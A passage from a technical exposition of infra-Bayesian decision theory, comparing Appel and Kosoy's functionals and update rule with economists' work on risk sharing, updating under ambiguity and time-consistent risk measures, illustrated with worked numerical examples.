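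The infra-Bayesian supremum can, because it keeps only the pairs (m, b) that belong to both advisers' sets. A pair belongs to the first set if b ≥ α₁(m) and to the second if b ≥ α₂(m), so the smallest constant left for m is the larger of the two penalties. As the comparison of Ann and Bob showed, a higher penalty function means a higher value for every payoff. The supremum is therefore the lowest monotone concave functional that is at least as high as both h₁ and h₂. Its value at f is the largest

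wh₁(f₁) + (1 − w)h₂(f₂)

over weights w and payoffs f₁ and f₂ with wf₁ + (1 − w)f₂ ≤ f.

For the bet on yellow, let w = 1/2. Let f₁ pay −1 on red and 1 on the other colours, and let f₂ pay −1 on black and 1 on the other colours. Their average is the bet on yellow. The first adviser knows the share of red balls, so values f₁ at −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3. The second values f₂ at 1/3 for the same reason.

This calculation needs negative payoffs, which Appel and Kosoy's first version does not allow. If payoffs must stay between 0 and 1, f₁ and f₂ must both pay 0 on red and black. The supremum then values the bet on yellow at 0, so it no longer combines the two advisers' knowledge. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to all bounded payoffs mainly because operations like the supremum behave better there.

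### When there is no supremum

If one adviser is certain that the probability of tails is 0.6 and the other that it is 0.4, no pair belongs to both sets. The formula leads to the same contradiction. Let f₁ pay t on tails and −t on heads, and let f₂ pay the opposite. The first adviser values f₁ at 0.2t and the second values f₂ at the same amount, but the average of the two payoffs is zero in both states. A supremum would therefore have to assign a payoff of zero a value of at least 0.2t for every t, which is impossible.

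Milder conflicts leave some pairs in common, but too few for the supremum to be an infradistribution. By Appel and Kosoy's test, the supremum is an infradistribution exactly when it assigns the sure payoffs 0 and 1 the values 0 and 1. In terms of pairs, the intersection must contain one with b = 0 and one with λ + b = 1. For cash-additive functionals, each condition requires a probability distribution to which both advisers give a penalty of zero.

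Relative entropy is zero only at the reference distribution, so two entropic functionals with different references never have a supremum, however close the references are. With θ = 1 and references that give tails probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the larger of the two penalties is smallest at the fair coin, where it equals 0.0204. A supremum would therefore assign 0.0204 to a payoff of zero, but normalisation requires 0. Subtracting this constant from every value restores normalisation, but for some payoffs the result is then lower than the value given by one of the original functionals.

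Without cash additivity, a user has to check that the combined functional assigns the correct values to both sure payoffs, 0 and 1. For two states with payoffs x and y, the infradistributions min(x, x + y) and min(y, x + y) have only one measure in common, which gives each state a mass of 1. Their supremum is therefore x + y, which correctly assigns 0 to a sure 0 but assigns 2 to a sure 1.

The test is also weaker when payoffs must stay between 0 and 1. The advisers who are certain of 0.6 and 0.4 then pass it, and their supremum assigns 0.6 to a sure payoff of 1/2.

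A larger group of advisers, even an infinite one, has a supremum if every finite subgroup has one. Checking only pairs is not enough. Suppose the only possible colours are red, black and yellow, and each of three advisers rules out a different one. Any two advisers leave one colour possible, but all three together leave none.

### Two parties dividing a payoff

In finance, the two functionals often belong to parties who can each take part of a position. Barrieu and El Karoui study, for example, a firm that is exposed to a risk such as bad weather and sells some of it to an investor. If the first party takes f₁ and the second takes f₂, the highest total value they can reach is

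(h₁ □ h₂)(f) = sup of h₁(f₁) + h₂(f₂) over all f₁ and f₂ with f₁ + f₂ = f.

This is the risk-sharing convolution. Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi (2007) show in *Optimal risk sharing for law invariant monetary utility functions* that a division attains this total exactly when it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division helps one party without hurting the other. The equivalence depends on cash additivity, which ensures that a sure payment between the parties leaves the total unchanged.

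The penalty on m is the maximum over f of the total minus m(f). Since f = f₁ + f₂, this difference separates into h₁(f₁) − m(f₁) and h₂(f₂) − m(f₂), and f₁ and f₂ can vary independently. The two maxima are α₁(m) and α₂(m), so the penalty on m is their sum. Barrieu and El Karoui prove this for convex risk measures whose convolution is finite at zero.

For the entropic pair, adding the penalties doubles the cost of every model, which has the same effect as halving θ. The bet on tails is then worth

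−2 ln((1 + e^(−1/2))/2) = 0.4381.

Each party takes half the bet and values that half at 0.2191. The worst-case probability of tails is 0.3775, compared with 0.2689 for one party alone. The supremum stays at 0.3799 because the two penalties are equal, so taking the larger one changes nothing.

Barrieu and El Karoui call 1/θ the risk tolerance. They show that the tolerances of entropic parties with the same reference add up, and that each party's best share is proportional to its tolerance. Ten parties with θ = 1 would together value the bet at 0.4875, close to its expected payoff of 0.5, which makes sense when each bears a tenth of the risk. But a single person who hears the same opinion from ten advisers still bears all the risk, and adding the penalties would make that person less cautious merely because the advice was repeated. Adding is appropriate for one person if each penalty measures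 how badly a model fits an independent set of data, since the log-likelihoods of independent data also add up.

The convolution requires less agreement than the supremum. According to Jouini and colleagues, it is finite for every payoff if some measure has a finite penalty for both parties, and infinite for every payoff otherwise. *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives Via Minimization of Risk Measures* (2007) gives an example of the infinite case, in which one party is certain of a distribution that the other excludes.

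The entropic advisers with references 0.6 and 0.4 have no supremum, but their convolution is finite and values a payoff of zero at 0.0408. If they bet 0.203 against each other at even odds, each values its side of the bet at 0.0204, and the two values add up to 0.0408. This total is the gain two parties would see in trading, but for one person relying on both advisers, it would be a sign that the advice is inconsistent.

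### Where the supremum and the convolution agree

For crisp functionals, the supremum and the convolution are the same. Every penalty is either zero or infinite, so the larger penalty and the sum are both zero where α₁ and α₂ are both zero, and infinite everywhere else. Either operation therefore keeps only the distributions that belong to both sets. The bet on yellow illustrates this with payoffs. The two advisers can divide it into f₁/2 and f₂/2, which they value at 1/6 each, for a total of 1/3.

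The larger of two finite nonnegative numbers equals their sum only if the smaller one is zero. The two operations therefore give different values for some payoff whenever some measure has a positive, finite penalty under both functionals. They agree if at least one of the functionals is crisp.

Barrieu and El Karoui treat access to hedging trades as another party in the convolution. If the trades can have any size, the penalty stays the same for distributions under which no trade makes a profit on average and becomes infinite for all others. For example, suppose someone values bets on the urn using the entropic functional with θ = 1 and an even three-way split as the reference, and can buy or sell bets on red at a price of 1/3. Then only distributions with p(red) = 1/3 have a finite penalty. Buying 0.38 of a bet on red raises the value of a bet on black from 0.237 to 0.253. The supremum of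 this entropic functional and the functional of the adviser who knows the share of red balls also values the bet on black at 0.253.

Risk sharing can also move large losses to the party whose functional is least sensitive to them. The earlier position, which loses 10 with a probability of 1 percent, is worth −5.40 to an entropic party with θ = 1 and −0.2 to a party that uses the mean of the worst half. The best division gives the entropic party the first 0.70 of the loss and the other party the remaining 9.30, for a total value of −0.196.

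Jouini and colleagues find this pattern more generally when one party uses expected shortfall and the other is strictly averse to risk in the lower tail. The party using expected shortfall takes all losses beyond some threshold, and they conclude that the measure is not very prudent. Value at Risk, which is not convex, gives a worse result. At the 5 percent level it does not reflect losses in an event with a probability of 1 percent, so the other party can pass on a loss of any size in that event without raising the measured risk of the party using Value at Risk.

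## Updating on an observation

When an agent learns that the true state lies in an event E, it can apply Bayes' rule by dropping the states outside E and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This works well for a single probability distribution, but when the agent judges plans by their worst case over several distributions, updating each one this way can make it abandon its own plan.

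Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and two candidate priors:

| Prior | A | B | C | Probability of E = {A, B} | A, given E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| p₂ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The agent will learn whether the state is C. If it is, the agent receives 1. If not, the agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 on A and 0 on B, and a sure 0.4. Before the agent learns this, the plan to bet has an expected payoff of 0.75 under p₁ and 0.7 under p₂, so its worst case is 0.7. The plan to take the sure 0.4 has an expected payoff of 0.55 under p₁ and 0.76 under p₂. Its worst case is 0.55, so the agent plans to bet.

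The agent then learns that E has occurred. Updating each prior separately gives A a probability of 2/3 or 1/4, which makes the bet worth only 0.25, so the agent takes the sure 0.4, even though it had planned to bet in exactly this case. In advance, p₂'s low probability of A was offset by its high probability of C, where the agent would have received 1. Updating on E removes C from the calculation, and so removes that offset.

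An agent that foresees this reversal would rather not learn whether C has occurred. If it commits to the bet without learning this, its plan is worth 0.7, but if it learns, it will end up with the plan worth 0.55. It would therefore give up as much as 0.15 in every state to avoid learning. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use this kind of argument for dynamic consistency, the requirement that the plan an agent judges best in advance is still best after the observation. Updating each prior separately satisfies a different requirement, consequentialism, under which preferences after an observation do not depend on what would have happened otherwise.

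### The infra-Bayesian rule

Appel and Kosoy keep the payoff on C in the calculation. Their rule updates a functional h as follows:

1. Take a payoff function f on the observed event E.
2. Choose a payoff function g for the states outside E. Infra-Bayesian texts call g the off-history utility.
3. Join the two into a payoff function f★g, which equals f on E and g elsewhere, and compute h(f★g).
4. Subtract h(0★g), the value when the payoff on E is zero.
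5. Divide by S = h(1★g) − h(0★g), the difference that a payoff of 1 instead of 0 on E would make.

The updated functional is therefore

h_E(f) = [h(f★g) − h(0★g)] / [h(1★g) − h(0★g)].

The last two steps restore normalisation, so that a payoff of 0 on E is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 is worth 1. In the example, g is a single number, the payoff on C:

| Payoff on E | Advance value, g(C) = 1 | Updated value, g(C) = 1 | Advance value, g(C) = 0 | Updated value, g(C) = 0 |
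|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sure 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |

The agent plans to bet if C pays 1 and to take the sure 0.4 if C pays 0. In both cases, it still wants to follow its plan after observing E. The plan changes when C pays 4/7, or about 0.571.

Dynamic consistency follows from rearranging the formula:

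h(f★g) = h(0★g) + S · h_E(f).

Neither h(0★g) nor S depends on f, so as long as S is positive, the updated functional ranks the payoffs on E exactly as h ranked the corresponding plans. Updating divides the differences in value by S. With g(C) = 1, S is 0.75, so the bet's lead of 0.15 before the observation becomes 0.2 after it.

The identity covers only plans that have the same payoffs outside E. Hanany and Klibanoff use an example to explain why a stronger requirement would be unreasonable. A person divides a fixed budget between bets on several events. Whichever event occurs, the person would then prefer to have bet the whole budget on it, but that doesn't make the original division a mistake.

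For a single probability distribution, the choice of g makes no difference. The expected payoff of f★g is the sum of a part from E and a part from outside E. Subtracting h(0★g) removes the part from outside E, and dividing by S, which in this case is the probability of E, gives Bayes' rule. With several distributions, the worst case for f★g can differ from the worst case for 0★g, so the part from outside E may not cancel.

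The order of observations doesn't matter if the agent uses the same g throughout. Each update only shifts and rescales the values of plans that pay g in the excluded states. Since normalisation fixes both the shift and the scale, updating first on E and then on a smaller event gives the same functional as updating on the smaller event directly.

### What happens to the ruled-out probability

The same rule can be applied to each pair (m, b). The agent keeps the part of m on E and turns the rest into a constant, the integral of g over the excluded states:

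(m, b) becomes (m on E, b + m(0★g) − h(0★g)) / S,

where the division by S applies to both components. Under p₂, for example, C has probability 0.6. If C pays 1, this contributes a constant of 0.6. Subtracting h(0★g) = 0.25 leaves 0.35, and dividing by 0.75 gives 7/15. The updated pairs are:

| Payoff on C | Prior | Mass on A | Mass on B | Scale λ | Constant b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁ | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 | 0 |
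| 1 | p₂ | 0.133 | 0.400 | 8/15 | 7/15 |
| 0 | p₁ | 1.250 | 0.625 | 1.875 | 0 |
| 0 | p₂ | 0.250 | 0.750 | 1 | 0 |

The original functional was crisp, with λ = 1 and b = 0 for both priors, but neither updated functional is crisp. Updating a crisp functional with g = 1 gives λ + b = 1 for every pair from its priors, so the result is cohomogenous. Updating with g = 0 gives b = 0 for every pair, so the result is homogenous. Values of g between 0 and 1 need not give either property. For example, if C pays 0.5, the scales are 1.304 and 0.696, and the updated value of a sure 0.4 is 0.522.

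Updating can also break cash additivity. With g(C) = 1, a payoff of 0.5 on A and 0 on B has an updated value of 0.333. Adding 0.5 in both states raises that value to 0.8, which is an increase of 0.467 rather than 0.5. So an agent who starts with Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst case over a set of priors may, after observing one event, have a functional that is not even variational.

The economists Mark Machina and David Schmeidler (1992) had already updated a preference by keeping the planned payoffs on the excluded states and applying the original functional, which is the infra-Bayesian rule before normalisation. In a 2008 version of *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff accept that this rule is dynamically consistent but object that it takes variational preferences out of their class. They look for rules under which a model's axioms still hold after an observation.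 Appel and Kosoy instead enlarge the class. When S is positive, updating an infradistribution gives another infradistribution, which is a reason to allow measures whose mass differs from 1.

### Updating each prior separately

Prior-by-prior updating also makes an assumption about the payoff on C, although that payoff doesn't appear in its formula. *Updating uncertainty-averse preferences* (Li 2022) characterises the rule by an axiom called conditional consistency. Suppose an act pays f on E and a constant x elsewhere. If the act is worth the same as a sure x before the observation, then f must be worth x once E is observed.

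For the bet on A, this means solving

x = min(0.5 + 0.25x, 0.1 + 0.6x),

which gives x = 0.25. For the sure 0.4, the solution is 0.4. The rule therefore values the bet as if C paid 0.25 and the sure payoff as if C paid 0.4. If C really pays the same amount in both cases, the updated comparison is not the one the agent made when planning.

In the example, prior-by-prior updating gives the same two values as the infra-Bayesian rule with g(C) = 0, but only because p₂ is the worst case throughout. Suppose the agent can instead choose between a bet that pays 1 on B and a sure 0.5, with C still paying 0. In advance, the bet is worth 0.25 and the sure payoff 0.2. The infra-Bayesian rule updates these values to 0.625 and 0.5, but prior-by-prior updating values the bet at only 0.333, so the agent would switch to the sure payoff.

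Li extends the rule to variational preferences. If a distribution q on E can result from several priors, its new penalty is

α_E(q) = min of α(p)/p(E), over all priors p whose Bayesian update is q.

Dividing by p(E) raises the penalty more for priors that gave the observed event a low probability. Suppose p₁ has no penalty and p₂ has a penalty of 0.1. After E, the penalty on p₂ rises to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The bet on A is then worth 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 instead of 0.25, so the agent prefers it to the sure 0.4. This partly answers an old criticism of prior-by-prior updating, that it treats all priors alike however badly they predicted the observation. In a crisp functional the penalties are zero, so dividing them by p(E) has no effect.

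Confidence preferences, which divide expected utility by a confidence level d(p), have a similar rule. The new confidence in q is the largest value of 1 − (1 − d(p))/p(E) over the priors p that update to q, provided this is positive. For example, a prior with confidence 0.9 falls to confidence 0.75 if it gave the event E a probability of 0.4, and drops out if it gave E a probability of 0.1.

### Maximum likelihood and the best possible payoff

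Another response to the criticism is to keep only the priors that gave E the highest probability. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) gives axioms for this maximum-likelihood rule. In the example, the rule keeps p₁ and discards p₂, so the bet is worth 0.667.

The infra-Bayesian rule with g = 1 is closely related. For a crisp functional, S is then the highest probability that any prior gives E, which is 0.75 here. Let ℓ(p) be the likelihood of E under p divided by that maximum, and write E_p[f | E] for the expected payoff after updating p on E. For payoffs between 0 and 1,

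h_E(f) = min over p of { ℓ(p) · E_p[f | E] + 1 − ℓ(p) }.

A prior with maximum likelihood has ℓ = 1, so all its weight stays on the bet's actual payoff. A less likely prior is still included in the minimum, but a fraction 1 − ℓ of its weight goes to a fictitious payoff of 1. For p₂, ℓ is 8/15, so its value for the bet rises from 0.25 to 0.6. Maximum likelihood updating takes the minimum over only the priors with ℓ = 1, so its value is never below the value for g = 1.

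The choice between the infra-Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updates can affect what the agent does. Suppose the sure option pays 0.63 and the bet pays 1 on C. Before the observation, the sure option is worth 0.7225 and the bet 0.7. After E, the infra-Bayesian values are 0.63 and 0.6, so the agent still prefers the sure option. Under maximum likelihood, the bet is worth 0.667, so the agent switches to it.

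The two rules agree when the set of priors is the core of a convex capacity. A capacity ν is convex if ν(F ∪ G) + ν(F ∩ G) is at least ν(F) + ν(G) for all events F and G. Its core is the set of distributions that give every event at least its capacity. For example, let the capacity of each event be the lower of its probabilities under p₁ and p₂. This capacity is convex, and its core includes distributions that aren't mixtures of p₁ and p₂. One of them, (0.45, 0.3, 0.25), also gives E a probability of 0.75, so maximum likelihood keeps it. After the update, it gives A a probability of 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. With the whole core as the set of priors, both rules value the bet at 0.6.

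This holds for every payoff between 0 and 1 because, when a capacity is convex, two payoff functions that never rank two states in opposite ways share a worst-case distribution in the core. Both f★1 and 0★1 have their highest payoff outside E, so they share a worst case. Since this distribution is the worst case for 0★1, it gives the states outside E their lowest possible probability and E its highest.

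For events, the common result is the Dempster–Shafer rule. Wang (2003), in *Conditional preferences and updating*, gives it as

ν(F | E) = [ν(F ∪ Eᶜ) − ν(Eᶜ)] / [1 − ν(Eᶜ)],

where F is a part of E and Eᶜ is the event that E doesn't occur. This is the infra-Bayesian formula with g = 1, applied to a bet on F. In the example it gives (0.7 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.6.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also studied update rules for capacities that fix a payoff on the excluded event in advance. Wang reports that if the updated preference must again come from a capacity, this payoff has to be the best or the worst possible, which means g = 1 or g = 0 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Appel and Kosoy's class is wide enough to allow every value in between.

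Wang derives the rules differently, by asking whether a person cares which of two uncertainties resolves first. If the person is always indifferent to the order, updating follows Bayes' rule. If indifference is required only when the payoffs rise in the same direction along each uncertainty, the person values payoffs with a capacity and updates it by the Dempster–Shafer rule. Wang keeps preferences consistent over time by valuing later stages first. The value this gives the whole plan may differ from the value found by applying the initial capacity directly to the final payoffs.

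### Rules that depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff set the payoff outside E to what the agent's chosen plan gives there, but they use this payoff only to select the new beliefs. For a set of priors, they keep those whose Bayesian updates give the plan a high enough value to justify continuing with it.

They also assume that the agent can randomise, which changes the best plan when C pays 1. Choosing the bet with probability 21/26 and the sure 0.4 otherwise gives an expected payoff of 0.712 under both priors, which is better than either option alone. For this plan to remain worth following, the agent must retain some distribution that gives A probability 0.4, at which the two options are equally good. The rule that keeps the most priors then allows every probability of A from 0.4 to 0.667. If C pays 0, the best plan is the sure 0.4, whose value doesn't depend on the probability of A,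 and the rule keeps the whole range from 0.25 to 0.667.

| Rule | Payoff on C used for the update | Updated value of the bet | Updated value of the sure 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian, g(C) = 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Infra-Bayesian, g(C) = 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| Prior by prior | each option's own updated value | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| Maximum likelihood | none | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Hanany and Klibanoff, C pays 1 | that of the plan, 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
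| Hanany and Klibanoff, C pays 0 | that of the plan, 0 | 0.250 | 0.400 |

When C pays 1, the agent is willing to carry out its randomised plan but no longer strictly prefers it. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule can always avoid such ties if the updated preference must rank plans by their worst case over a set of distributions on E. Such a rule also cannot always preserve the full ranking of the feasible plans that agree outside E. The infra-Bayesian rule avoids the ties and preserves the ranking because it can change λ and b. With g(C) = 1, it gives the randomised choice an updated value of 0.615, above the 0.6 for the bet.

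*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* gives a set of rules for updating a variational preference. The rules start with a worst-case distribution r for the chosen plan that also supports continuing with it. To find the new penalty on a distribution q on E, Hanany and Klibanoff build a full distribution that agrees with r outside E and spreads the probability r(E) over E in the proportions of q. They take the original penalty on this distribution, subtract the lowest penalty that any choice of q would give, and divide by r(E). They divide because payoffs on E had weight r(E) in the advance value but have weight 1 afterwards.

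For the entropic functional, this rule gives the original penalty with its reference distribution P updated by Bayes' rule and θ unchanged. This is because the relative entropy of the full distribution with respect to P is r(E) times the relative entropy of q with respect to P given E, plus terms that don't involve q. The subtraction removes those terms, and the division removes r(E). Li's rule for variational preferences gives the same answer.

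The two approaches agree here because the entropic functional satisfies the sure-thing principle, so payoffs outside E never affect the ranking of payoffs on E. If p₁ is the reference and θ = 1, the bet on A is as good as a sure 0.547 after E, whatever C pays. The infra-Bayesian rule gives the same ranking but different values. With g(C) = 1, it values both the bet and the sure 0.547 at 0.568. Converting such values back into sure payoffs keeps the functional entropic after the update.

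### Observations that are only more or less likely

An observation need not divide the states cleanly into possible and impossible. A thermometer reading, for example, is likely at some temperatures and less likely at others. Let L(x) be the probability that state x produces the observation. The rule is the same as before, except that f★g now means

L(x) f(x) + (1 − L(x)) g(x).

Here g(x) is the payoff in state x if the agent doesn't see the observation, so g has to be defined on every state. Appel and Kosoy derive this version from the ordinary one by adding a second variable that records whether the agent saw the observation, and then updating on the event that it did.

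Suppose an alarm always sounds in state A, sounds half the time in B and never sounds in C, and let g = 1 everywhere. The joined payoffs for the bet on A are 1 on A, 0.5 on B and 1 on C, and their worst-case value is 0.85. With a payoff of 0 after the alarm, the value is 0.375, so the updated value of the bet is (0.85 − 0.375)/0.625 = 0.76. This is higher than the 0.6 it was worth when the agent learned only that C hadn't occurred, because the alarm is also evidence against B.

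Likelihoods also solve a continuity problem. Infradistributions assign values to continuous payoff functions, but joining f and g at the boundary of an event can create a jump. There is no jump if the event and its complement are both closed, as they are when the agent has seen a finite history of actions and observations, each from a finite set. For other events, a continuous L keeps the joined function continuous.

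### Updating a mixture of hypotheses

A Bayesian agent with several hypotheses updates each one and multiplies its prior weight by the probability it gave the observation. The infra-Bayesian formula for a mixture has the same form. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ, functional hᵢ and updated functional hᵢ,E, the updated mixture is

h_E(f) = Σ wᵢ Sᵢ hᵢ,E(f) / Σ wᵢ Sᵢ, where Sᵢ = hᵢ(1★g) − hᵢ(0★g).

The proof uses the identity for dynamic consistency, which gives hᵢ(f★g) − hᵢ(0★g) = Sᵢ hᵢ,E(f). Averaging this over the hypotheses gives the numerator, and setting f = 1 gives the denominator.

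In the Bayesian case, Sᵢ is the probability of E. In general, it measures how much the payoff on E matters under hypothesis i, given g. If the hypothesis is crisp, Sᵢ is its highest probability of E when g = 1 and its lowest when g = 0.

For example, suppose one hypothesis is the pair of priors p₁ and p₂, and the other is the single distribution (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), under which E has probability 0.4 and the bet on A is worth 0.5 after E. Each starts with a weight of 1/2. If C pays 1, the first hypothesis has S = 0.75, so its weight rises to 0.75/1.15 = 0.652 and the bet is worth 0.565 after the update. If C pays 0, both hypotheses have S = 0.4, so the weights don't change and the bet is worth 0.375.

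### When nothing is at stake

The rule fails if S = 0, because it divides by S. In Bayesian updating, the divisor is zero only when the observed event had probability zero, but here it also depends on g.

Suppose the agent in the example adds a third prior, which assigns probability 1 to C. If C pays 0, this prior gives every plan an expected payoff of 0. It is the worst case whatever the agent receives on E, so h(1★g) and h(0★g) are both 0 and the update fails. If C pays 1, the same prior gives every plan an expected payoff of 1, so it has no effect on the worst case and the updated values are still 0.6 and 0.4.

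In general, S = 0 means that raising the payoff on E from 0 to 1 wouldn't improve the worst case, so h gives the agent no basis for choosing among payoffs between 0 and 1 on E. This problem is less serious in a mixture, because a hypothesis with Sᵢ = 0 gets no weight after the update. The agent continues with the hypotheses under which its choice matters, and the update fails only if there are none.

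Hanany and Klibanoff avoid the problem for sets of priors by updating only on events that have positive probability under every prior. This condition rules out the third prior even when C pays 1, a case the infra-Bayesian rule can handle.

### Do beliefs now depend on utilities?

In ordinary Bayesian updating, two agents with the same prior and evidence have the same posterior, even if they want different things. In infra-Bayesian updating, the posterior can also depend on what an agent would have received in a state that didn't occur. In the mixture above, an agent that would have received 1 on C raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.652, while an agent that would have received 0 leaves it at 0.5. The payoff on C may therefore seem to be evidence about the world.

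The agents still share the original functional h, which doesn't depend on g, and they agree on what they observed. The updated functional summarises h for choosing among plans that yield g outside E. Agents with different g choose among different plans, so they need different summaries. On this view, S is better understood as a measure of what is at stake than as the probability of the evidence. Anyone who wants to report evidence independently of goals can report h and the observation, and let each user supply g.

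The updated preference must have some dependence of this kind if the agent is to follow its plans after an observation. In the example, the agent strictly prefers the bet when C pays 1 and the sure 0.4 when C pays 0. If the updated preference ignored the payoff on C, it would be the same in both cases, so the agent could at best be indifferent between the bet and the sure 0.4.

Hanany and Klibanoff show that even indifference after an observation may not be enough to preserve a person's plans. In their urn, a third of the balls are black, between 1/4 and 5/12 are red, and the rest are yellow. A person chooses between bets on black and red, then learns that the ball isn't yellow. The person plans to bet on black if yellow pays 0, and on red if yellow pays 1. Believing that black and red are equally likely would make both plans acceptable. Adding a third option that pays 19/36 on both colours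 doesn't change the best plans. But after the observation, the person must now give black a probability of at least 19/36 to keep the plan to bet on black, and at most 17/36 to keep the plan to bet on red, so no single set of updated beliefs supports both plans.

The objection is correct that an updated infradistribution isn't a belief in the usual sense, but removing g would bring back the reversals. The objection is also practical, because to update, the agent has to know what it would have received in every state it can now exclude, which may be hard to compute after a long history. Prior-by-prior updating doesn't need this information. Restricting the original penalty can also make g unnecessary, but this limits which observations the agent can plan for.

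Which requirement to give up depends on the purpose of the model. Someone designing an agent can choose its update rule in advance, and no rule does better by the agent's initial standard than a dynamically consistent one. A model of how people behave may do better with prior-by-prior updating. Li cites an experiment by Dominiak and colleagues (2012), in which subjects faced a version of Ellsberg's urn with an observation partway through. Their choices often respected consequentialism and violated dynamic consistency.

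## Valuing plans over several periods

An agent that updates each prior separately can abandon its own plan. An agent that carries the off-history utility g avoids this, but it has to remember the utility it would have received on histories that did not occur. A third approach computes the value of a plan from the values the agent will assign later. The agent then cannot disagree with its later self, but this works only for some penalties.

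### Composing two stages

Suppose the agent first observes x, then observes y, and receives f(x, y). One functional, h₀, values payoffs that depend on x alone. After each x, another functional hₓ values what remains. Recursive composition applies them backwards in time:

h(f) = h₀(v), where v(x) = hₓ(f(x, ·)).

Suppose the first move goes left with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, with no penalty inside that range. After a left move, the agent holds the bet that pays 1 on tails and values it at 0.3799 using the entropic functional (θ = 1 and a fair coin as the reference). After a right move, it receives a sure 0.8. In the worst case, the first move goes left with probability 0.6, so the plan is worth 0.6 × 0.3799 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5479.

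To find the penalty behind h, split a joint distribution q into the probabilities r(x) of the first move and the conditional distributions qₓ. Writing out both minima gives

h(f) = min over r of { Σ r(x) · min over qₓ of [E_qₓ[f] + αₓ(qₓ)] + α₀(r) }.

The choice of qₓ after one move does not restrict the choice after another, so all the minima combine into a single minimum over q. The expected payoffs add up to E_q[f], and what remains is the penalty:

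α(q) = α₀(r) + Σ r(x) αₓ(qₓ).

The total penalty is the first-stage penalty plus the expected later penalty. With finitely many states, this sum is convex and lower semicontinuous, so it is also the smallest penalty that generates h. In the example, the worst case assigns probability 0.6 to left and 0.2689 to tails after left, which gives an expected payoff of 0.4814. The first-stage penalty is zero. The later penalty is 0.1109, weighted by 0.6 because the coin is tossed only after a left move. Adding the expected payoff and the total penalty again gives 0.5479.

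Appel and Kosoy call this construction the semidirect product, and the rule is visible in their set form. Murphy, the adversary of infra-Bayesian texts, picks a pair (m, b) for the first stage and a pair (mₓ, bₓ) for each x. The resulting measure on (x, y) is the ordinary product of m with the mₓ, and the resulting constant is

b + ∫ bₓ dm(x).

This is the penalty rule when every measure has mass 1. If m has mass below 1, the later constants count for less, as they do after an unlikely move.

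Applying the rule repeatedly extends it to any number of periods, and the total penalty becomes the expected sum of the one-period penalties along the history. One can therefore build a consistent functional backwards from the last date, as *Dynamic Variational Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2005) proves for finite event trees. At each node, the penalty on distributions over the next branches can be any convex, lower semicontinuous function that has minimum zero and is finite for some distribution giving every branch a positive probability.

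### Testing a penalty that already exists

Often the user starts with a penalty α on whole histories and wants to know whether it has this form. Maccheroni and colleagues state the requirement as a game against Nature, an imagined opponent who picks the distribution and pays the penalty for it. Nature can buy q at the outset for α(q). It can also buy a cheaper distribution p with the same first-move probabilities, wait for the first move, and then pay to change the conditional distribution from pₓ to qₓ. The two routes lead to the same distribution, and the no-gain condition requires them to cost the same:

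α(q) = min over p with first-move probabilities r of { α(p) + Σ r(x) αₓ(qₓ) }.

The lowest α(p) among distributions with the same r is the first-stage penalty α₀(r), so this is the same penalty rule. Maccheroni and colleagues prove that a family of variational preferences with unbounded utility is dynamically consistent exactly when its penalties satisfy the condition, with later periods discounted. They summarize the result as saying that a decision maker is dynamically consistent if and only if he thinks Nature is too.

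The later penalties needed for the test can be computed with Li's rule for updating each prior separately. If α has the additive form, the minimisation in Li's rule can set every other term to zero, leaving exactly αₓ(q), as long as some first-stage distribution with no penalty gives x a positive probability. So the user can compute α₀ and the αₓ from α, combine them using the additive form, and compare the result with α.

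For penalties that pass, the choice of g also matters less. A plan's value depends on its payoffs after x only through hₓ, so the infra-Bayesian update ranks those payoffs as hₓ does for every g under which they still affect the plan's value.

In *Convex risk measures and the dynamics of their penalty functions* (2006), Föllmer and Penner prove the corresponding theorem for convex risk measures, under continuity conditions and relative to a fixed reference measure. They call a sequence of risk measures time-consistent if two positions that are certain to have the same risk tomorrow also have the same risk today. This is equivalent to recursive composition and to the additive penalty, which some authors call the cocycle property. According to *Time-consistency of cash-subadditive risk measures* (2015), Bion-Nadal obtained the penalty characterisation in continuous time, and Cheridito and colleagues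 obtained another in terms of acceptable positions. In the latter, a position is acceptable today exactly when it is the sum of a position that settles tomorrow and is acceptable today and a position that is certain to be acceptable tomorrow.

If q is the true distribution, the expected payoff of f is at least h(f) − α(q). The condition that Föllmer and Penner regard as new is that, when the functional h is time-consistent, this lower bound never falls on average as time passes, whichever q is true, though it can fall after bad luck.

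Over an infinite horizon, the capital requirement converges, but Föllmer and Penner show that its limit can be smaller than the position's actual loss. The limit covers the loss for every position exactly when the remaining penalty on a model tends to zero. A worst case over a set of distributions always meets this condition, because the remaining penalty is always zero.

### Relative entropy passes and the mean of the worst half fails

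For relative entropy the penalty rule is a familiar identity, the chain rule. The logarithm of a ratio of joint probabilities is the sum of a first-stage logarithm and a later one, and averaging under q gives

KL(q‖P) = KL(r‖P₀) + Σ r(x) KL(qₓ‖Pₓ),

where P₀ and Pₓ are the corresponding parts of the reference distribution P. Dividing by θ gives the penalty rule with the same θ at every stage. An entropic agent can therefore value a history in one step or in fifty and get the same number.

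The quadratic penalty almost has this form. Expanding the square of the density gives

α(q) = α₀(r) + Σ r(x) · [r(x)/P₀(x)] · αₓ(qₓ).

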